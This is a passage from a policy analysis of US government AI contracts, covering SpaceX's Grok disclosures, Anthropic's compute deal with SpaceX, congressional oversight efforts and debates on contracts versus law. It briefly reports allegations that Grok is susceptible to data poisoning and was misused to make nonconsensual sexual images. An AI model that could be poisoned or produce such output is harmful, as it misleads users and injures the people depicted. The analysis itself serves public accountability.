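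Close ties to the government can drive other customers away. SpaceX acknowledged that buyers might see it as "closely aligned with the U.S. government or military" and choose another supplier, and that foreign adversaries might target it. A European ministry that worries about Washington's influence over Starlink would probably worry about Grok too. But a quarrel with Washington could also be costly. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) notes that the prospectus didn't name Musk's work for the Trump administration as a risk, although that relationship is hard to separate from the company's federal business.

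On Grok, SpaceX disclosed several of the problems that government testers and advocacy groups had raised. It told investors that:

- people had alleged that Grok was susceptible to "data poisoning," the weakness that testers had reported
- authorities in several countries were investigating claims that people had used its AI to make sexual images of real people without consent, and of children
- features such as a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode carried a higher risk of harmful or misleading output
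- new laws could force it to restrict or remove those less constrained modes

These disclosures have the same limits as Anthropic's. They don't show that Grok would fail at military work, and SpaceX acknowledged only that others had made the data-poisoning claim. Still, SpaceX told investors more about Grok's weaknesses than the Pentagon has told the public. Shareholders can sue if they lose money because SpaceX hid a known problem, but citizens harmed by an agency's reliance on Grok may never learn that the agency used it.

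The AI business and government work can also compete for rockets. SpaceX plans to put AI data centers in orbit, and it warned that it may prioritize launching its own satellites over additional government contracts. SpaceX, the Pentagon's main launch company, could then become less interested in Pentagon business, and the Pentagon has few alternatives.

### Anthropic's payments to SpaceX

By late 2026, SpaceX's largest customer was probably Anthropic, which the Pentagon had excluded as a supplier. In May the two companies signed agreements that let Anthropic use about 325,000 Nvidia chips in SpaceX's data centers in and around Memphis. Anthropic agreed to pay a reduced rate for two months, then $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, nearly four times what the US government paid SpaceX in 2025.

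Weinberg and Wayt, in *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX's IPO Filing*, put the deal's value at about $40 billion. The 35 months at full price would come to almost $44 billion, but neither figure is guaranteed, because either company can end the agreements with 90 days' notice after the first three months. Unless they have changed those terms, SpaceX can count on only about $3.75 billion at any time. The $40 billion is therefore a little like the Pentagon's ceilings, although Anthropic has evidently been paying a far larger share of it than the Pentagon has of its ceilings.

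SpaceX's results for its first quarter as a public company already reflected the deal. The company reported that an unnamed "Customer B" supplied 19.5 percent of second-quarter revenue, or about $1.5 billion. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* infers that the customer was Anthropic, and the sum is consistent with two months of payments at a reduced rate.

The effect was much larger in the third quarter. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's revenue rose to $14.6 billion, including $7.56 billion from its AI business. If Anthropic paid the full price, it supplied $3.75 billion, about a quarter of SpaceX's revenue and half of the AI business's revenue. Google also rents computing from SpaceX. Much of the growth in Musk's AI business thus came from renting computers to Grok's competitors.

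The one-fifth figure in the prospectus is therefore out of date. If government revenue had stayed at its 2025 average of nearly $1 billion a quarter, it would have made up 7 percent of third-quarter revenue, or 13 percent if it had doubled. Government revenue may well be growing quickly, since the Space Force awarded SpaceX $6.45 billion in contracts shortly before the share offering (kamal, 2026, *SpaceX awarded $6.45B in Space Force contracts ahead of IPO*), though SpaceX will presumably earn that over several years.

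Taken literally, Hegseth's February post would have required SpaceX to choose between Anthropic and its own military customers, but Judge Lin had blocked it by the time SpaceX and Anthropic signed their agreement in May.

### Who could afford to walk away

SpaceX had much more federal business to lose than Anthropic when the Pentagon asked developers to accept "all lawful use." If xAI had refused, officials could have retaliated against its parent company, SpaceX, which had $3.9 billion in yearly government revenue. xAI accepted three weeks after SpaceX took it over. That fits the idea that dependence on government revenue makes a developer compliant, but it is weak evidence because nothing suggests that Musk wanted restrictions.

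The government would also find SpaceX much harder to replace than Claude. No other American company could quickly take over 11 of 12 national security launches and every flight to the space station. An official who thinks Grok is unsafe may hesitate to start a dispute with the company that launches the country's spy satellites. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but a developer that sells only AI doesn't have this leverage.

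OpenAI is in a weaker position than either side of that relationship. The Pentagon can switch to Gemini or Grok, though the lost revenue would barely affect OpenAI. OpenAI depends more on Emirati capital, American export licenses for its partners and investors' confidence that Washington won't turn against it, none of which appear in a contract database.

Anthropic and SpaceX depend on each other for now, but either can end their deal on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX ended it, SpaceX could use the computers Anthropic now uses to train Grok, and Anthropic would have to replace a very large supply of chips within the notice period. If Anthropic ended it, SpaceX would lose about a quarter of its revenue. The US government is not a party to the deal, but ending it could disrupt a model that agencies rely on.

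Public filings omit the most important parts of these relationships. OpenAI's draft prospectus is still confidential, so outsiders don't know what share of its revenue comes from American or foreign governments. The company will have to publish the document at least 15 days before it starts marketing shares to investors. SpaceX reports the government's share of its total revenue, but it groups Starlink's government customers with airlines and other businesses and doesn't disclose what agencies pay to use Grok. A prospectus also can't state the dollar value of a favorable tax rule, a quick export license or an official's reluctance to quarrel with a supplier, even when these are worth more to a company than all its sales to the government.

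## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The agreements differ more in how much of their text outsiders can read, and in who can act when somebody misuses a model, than in price. The table leaves out SpaceX's rocket contracts because they don't govern how anyone uses AI.

| Agreement | Instrument | Price or ceiling | Use terms | Who can enforce them | What is public | How either side can leave |
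|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Pentagon prototypes, 2025 | Other transaction agreements | $200 million ceiling each, about $2 million committed | Mostly unknown; Anthropic's two bans applied | Unknown | Redacted text | Unknown |
| Civilian subscriptions (OneGov) | Orders from GSA's price list | $1 or less, later discounted usage | White House rules; GSA's clause in new contracts | The agency, which can suspend use under the clause | Prices and the standard clause | Agency can stop ordering |
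| Claude Gov on military networks | Sales through partners such as Palantir | Not public | No mass surveillance of Americans, no lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, but without technical means | Court record | Pentagon excluded the company by statute |
| OpenAI, classified networks | Amended prototype agreement | Not public | "All lawful purposes," with some limits | Pentagon interprets; OpenAI says it can block requests | Excerpts and redacted documents | OpenAI says it can terminate |
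| Google, classified networks | Amended contract | Not public | "Any lawful government purpose" | Pentagon; Google has no veto | Leaked excerpts | Unknown |
| xAI, classified networks | Unpublished agreement | Not public | "All lawful use" | Unknown | Almost nothing | Unknown |
| US and UK model testing | Voluntary agreements | No price announced | Early access for testers | Nobody can compel access | Summaries and some results | Either side can stop cooperating |
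| UK and Anthropic, 2025 | Memorandum | None | Shared intentions | Practically nobody | Full text | Either side can walk away |
| OpenAI and the Emirates | Investment and data-center deals | Billions of dollars | Unknown | Unknown | Announcements and press reports | Unknown |

Terms are public mainly for lower-stakes uses, such as a chatbot that shortens emails. Anyone can read the British memorandum, which is barely binding, and GSA's clause, which is the same for every vendor. For classified networks, where models help commanders choose targets, the public knows only the sentences OpenAI chose to quote and what came out through a lawsuit and a leak.

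No developer appears to have had both firm limits and a way to enforce them. Anthropic's bans were unconditional, but the company couldn't see what officials asked Claude Gov. OpenAI says it can block requests, but it tied its limits to rules that the Pentagon interprets. Google accepted weaker limits and agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks.

A contract's price is a poor predictor of the terms a company will accept. The Pentagon offered Anthropic and xAI the same ceiling and the same opening commitment, but Anthropic refused to permit "all lawful use" and xAI agreed to it.

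Government buyers can also leave more easily when they depend less on the product. An agency can stop ordering ChatGPT immediately, but the Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off Claude.

The unknowns limit these comparisons, because unpublished terms could be stricter than the published ones.

### Who could hold an agency to account

Suppose a Pentagon analyst loads purchased phone records into a model, the model wrongly links a nurse in Ohio to a foreign suspect, and investigators start following her. She would probably never learn why, and the model's developer might never see the analyst's request.

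The nurse could not enforce the contract even if it forbade the search, because agreements like these bind only the parties who signed them, as Tillipman points out. She still has her constitutional rights, but to use them in court she would have to find out about the search and prove it happened.

A man whose disability claim was denied on a model's advice is in a better position, because the White House's rules for high-impact uses call for a way to appeal unless the agency has waived them. The rules apply whichever company's model the agency bought, and no developer had to negotiate for that protection.

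Officials inside the government could also catch misuse, but there are now fewer of them. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, warns that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the acquisition workforce just as the strategy calls for it to use more discretion. It says the integrity of procurement is at risk because the power to waive rules exceeds the capacity to oversee waivers.

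### What senators have asked

Members of Congress have tried to learn the contracts' terms. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth on March 23, 2026, and two days later the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released letters from six Democratic senators to the heads of companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and xAI. The six described themselves as among Congress's most vocal supporters of modernizing national security with new technology.

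The senators put nine questions to each company. Several were familiar, such as whether the contract requires a person to supervise autonomous attacks. Others were about what happens after someone discovers misuse, including how engineers with security clearances could alert bosses who have none, when the company would tell Congress about unlawful use, and whether its contract limits its right to do so. This second group may be the most useful questions anyone has put to the companies, because good answers would give some practical force to clauses that currently depend on the Pentagon policing itself.

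The senators asked for answers by April 3. But a letter can't compel anyone to reply, and senators in the minority can't issue a committee subpoena by themselves.

Warren wrote to Hegseth again on July 6. She complained that, despite earlier requests from Congress, the Pentagon had given no details of the eight May agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use." This time she asked for the full text of each agreement and the changes each side had proposed during the talks. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower terms that it had refused Anthropic, and whether talks with any other companies had failed. Her other questions were whether officials had discussed Reflection's award with Donald Trump Jr., and how the Pentagon compares the accuracy of different models. She asked for answers by July 20.

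Auditors have not filled the gap either. GAO's 2025 review of other transaction agreements covered programs that build missiles and satellites. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a provision in this year's defense bill, apparently the Senate's version, that would require the Pentagon to report these agreements publicly in the same way as other contracts. This would help outsiders do some of the work. Under this rule, OpenAI's $3.5 million deal with Cyber Command would have appeared in the ordinary spending data. The use terms would still be private, because spending records list amounts and dates but not contract clauses.

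### The laws Congress has passed

Congress does most of its work on military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense policy bill that it passes every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026, which is already law. Several concern oversight:

- The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days when it waives its own review rules for an autonomous weapon, and explain why.
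- A Pentagon team must develop a standard way to assess AI models by June 2027, and the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by January 2028.
- A committee of senior officials must report by January 31, 2027, on how to adopt very advanced AI and guard against its misuse.
- Each intelligence agency must track the safety and lawfulness of its AI systems, among other qualities, as Lawfare describes.

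These provisions require the Pentagon to study and report, but they don't stop it from using a model for surveillance or targeting. The assessments are also slow. Developers release new models several times a year, so the military could adopt and replace a model before its assessment is due. The requirement covers "major" systems, defined as those with at least 500 users a year. A model that 60 specialists use to pick targets could therefore fall outside it, while a widely used office chatbot would be covered. Basumallik and his colleagues note that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

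Another gap in the act, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, is that it doesn't address the spread of subscription systems such as Palantir's Maven, which leave the military with less expertise of its own to understand the risks.

Congress isn't always the more cautious party, either. According to Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe*, lawmakers proposed in 2025 to relax the rules on cost data and testing that help the Pentagon check contractors' claims.

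### The limits Congress is debating

The dispute with Anthropic led to more ambitious bills. According to Just Security (2026), five senators with national security credentials introduced military AI bills in May and June 2026, and the bills are one of the first serious attempts in Congress to set safeguards for the military use of AI.

Senator Slotkin's and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bills would both forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons. That is one of three uses Slotkin's bill would forbid, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Gillibrand's would also bar domestic surveillance and most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. Senator Adam Schiff's bill also covers autonomous weapons, and would give a human commander the final say over their actions. It would require detailed records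 of how the military chose its targets and protect whistleblowers, as Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic’s Pentagon Fallout* reports. Schiff's records and whistleblower rules would do more for accountability than another statement of principle, because they create evidence and protect the people most likely to bring it forward.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put a milder version into its draft of the 2027 defense bill in June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted. The draft would forbid AI to decide on a nuclear launch. Operators would have to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and military AI, step in and shut them down, and the systems would have to record how they selected targets.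 The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

The committee's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment," comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and his colleagues quote, explains that a person can assess the situation and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself, so the standard doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The Senate's draft would therefore allow some weapons that Anthropic's terms ruled out. The draft also relies heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

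The draft could be stronger on surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States. "Profile" would usefully add to the wording of OpenAI's contract, because it covers a single search through purchased data better than "tracking" does. But Liang finds the draft less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic bills, so a Pentagon lawyer might still read it as allowing some surveillance.

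The House's version requires much less. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and lists subjects the update must cover, such as how to identify the commander responsible for a use of force. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the House version for failing to strengthen human control. The group cites its own poll, in which 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. The Pentagon doesn't disagree with that statement, and few people would.

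In a memorandum signed on June 5, President Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to rewrite the directive. That deadline passed in early September. An earlier law requires the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change, but does not require Congress's consent. Unless OpenAI's contract is in fact tied to the 2023 version, a looser directive would also loosen the contract's clause on autonomous weapons.

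The bill was still not law in the second week of December. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on its own draft and the bill the House had passed in July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the House also released a version that day. The committee's announcement doesn't mention AI, and the committee's June limits may not have survived the negotiations.

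### Whether contracts can stand in for law

Tillipman calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract" and considers it profoundly inadequate. Unlike a statute, a contract does not go through hearings and votes, apply to every supplier, or last until Congress changes it. OpenAI's surveillance clause changed because users and employees were angry, and the company's chief executive announced the change on X.

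Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can also order changes to a standard federal contract or end it for its own convenience. Tillipman adds that the administration is cutting back the general purchasing rules, so more depends on the terms of each deal.

Others object to who makes the decision. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes Daniel Castro's argument that neither pressure from the executive branch nor private contract terms should settle questions about surveillance and autonomous weapons. Lawfare offers a hypothetical in which xAI refuses to let a future administration under a different president use Grok for civil rights enforcement. Many people who admired Anthropic's refusal would want the government to drop xAI at once. That is a good reason to let agencies choose their suppliers freely, and also not to let the beliefs of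 each supplier's founders determine the limits on government power.

A contract also covers only what the supplier sells. The Intercept mentions an August New York Times report about fully autonomous drones whose software runs on Nvidia chips. Anthropic's terms could keep Claude out of such a drone but had no effect on drones that use other software.

Still, contracts have advantages. They can be changed quickly. OpenAI added its clause on commercial data within three days of announcing the deal, whereas the Senate committee's draft was still not law six months after the committee approved it. Contracts can also be specific to a product, for instance by keeping a model off the computers inside weapons. And they can set limits where the law has none. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Warren acknowledged in her July letter. The six senators wrote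 that binding rules are Congress's job, but that "in the interim" it is reasonable for companies to attach conditions to powerful products.

The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) makes a broader case for procurement. A legal review of a finished weapon can only establish whether the military may use it, but a buyer can change what the company builds by writing its legal and policy aims into the technical requirements. For example, a navy could refuse to pay for a targeting system that doesn't record why it chose each target.

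This argument is persuasive when the government wants the safeguard. GSA, for example, wrote the seven-day and 72-hour reporting rules in its clause, wants the reports, and can suspend a supplier that fails to send them. The argument doesn't help when the safeguard is meant to restrain the government. The Pentagon did not want to enforce Anthropic's ban on surveillance, and the people the ban protected had no rights under it.

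Contracts are therefore a poor substitute for law in the cases that worry people most. They can make suppliers more accountable to agencies, and they can delay a harmful use if the developer controls the technology and is willing to use that control. A statute could make contracts more useful. If Congress guaranteed developers the right to report unlawful use to the relevant committees, whatever their contracts say, someone outside the Pentagon would at least hear about a breach.

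### Whether valuation pressure loosens the terms

Many people suspect that developers compromise on safety because they must justify very high valuations. If so, the companies that most need investors' money should accept the broadest government use of their models. The four model makers whose positions are known provide a small test of this prediction.

| Company | Finances at the time | What it did in 2026 |
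|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025; share sale four months away | Accepted "all lawful use" by February 23 |
| Anthropic | Lost more than $8 billion on operations in 2025; had just raised money | Refused on February 26 |
| OpenAI | Spent $34 billion in 2025 on $13 billion of revenue; about to close a $122 billion round | Accepted on February 27, with some limits |
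| Google | Very profitable, with no need to raise money | Accepted on April 27, with weaker limits |

The prediction fits the cases poorly. Two of the three companies that needed outside money accepted, and so did the one that didn't need it. Adding the rest of the May list doesn't help. Reflection, which was looking for investors, accepted, but so did Microsoft and Amazon, which are rich. That brings the totals to three of the four companies that needed outside money and all three that didn't.

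The contract terms also suggest that a greater need for money did not lead companies to accept weaker limits. OpenAI, which needed an extraordinary amount of money, got the strongest known limits of any company that accepted the Pentagon's standard, while Google, which needed none, agreed to change its filters on request.

These numbers are far too small to prove that rich companies are more compliant. The May list also includes only companies that agreed. If the Pentagon disclosed, in answer to Warren's question about failed negotiations, that two cash-rich companies had walked away, the comparison would look different.

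A defender of the claim could reply that Anthropic was free to refuse because it had just raised money. Refusing would have been harder for a company without cash, but Anthropic had held to its two remaining restrictions since the fall of 2025, before that round. It also gave up its other restrictions during those talks, which is as consistent with ordinary bargaining as with financial pressure.

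The simplest version of the claim is unlikely, because the Pentagon's money was too small a part of these companies' revenue to justify giving up a principle. A more plausible version is that investors fear what an angry government could do to the rest of a company's business. But Anthropic faced that danger in February and refused anyway, and its valuation had roughly quadrupled by November. Other boards may conclude that a company can refuse without serious financial harm, or only that a company with very popular models and a favorable injunction can.

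### Other explanations

Competition better explains OpenAI's and Google's choices, since each knew the Pentagon could turn to somebody else, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose differently when it had the same rivals.

The companies differ in their convictions about military use. Anthropic's leaders had kept the two bans since they first sold to the military. Musk has shown no sign of wanting limits on military use, so xAI may simply have agreed with the Pentagon. Google removed its pledge against weapons and surveillance a year before Hegseth demanded anything.

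Whether fear of exclusion could have motivated a company to accept depends on when it did so. xAI had accepted by February 23, four days before Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion, so the announcement can't have persuaded it, though the press had been reporting the Pentagon's threat since mid-February. OpenAI signed on the day of the exclusion, after a few days of talks. Google had two months to consider the exclusion, so fear is a more plausible motive in its case than in the other two.

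Politics is the hardest explanation to separate from the others, because it affects the Pentagon as well as the companies. The president called Anthropic "radical left" and the Pentagon called xAI a "national champion." The Pentagon may have accommodated OpenAI's safeguards because it liked OpenAI better, or because it needed a replacement for Claude that week. Warren raised this issue by asking whether the Pentagon offered other companies terms it had refused Anthropic.

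From the evidence, I think conviction best explains Anthropic and xAI, and competition and fear best explain Google. Almost any of these explanations could fit OpenAI, including money.

The drafts that Warren requested would be better evidence, because they would show who proposed each limit, who dropped it, and whether that happened before or after a threat. Board papers could show whether anyone at OpenAI connected the Pentagon's terms with the $122 billion round. Comparing OpenAI's terms across customers would be especially informative. If it gave Emirati agencies looser terms than it gave the Pentagon, fear of Hegseth could not explain the looser terms, and OpenAI's need for Emirati capital would become a serious possibility.

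The courts may also provide a test. If the full D.C. Circuit overturned Anthropic's exclusion, developers would have less reason to fear the Pentagon, while their competitors and their need for money would stay the same. The 2025 prototype agreements run out in the summer of 2027. If Google then asked for a firm ban on domestic surveillance, fear had probably been holding it back. If OpenAI had gone public by then and no longer needed a private round, its demands would show how much its need for money had mattered.
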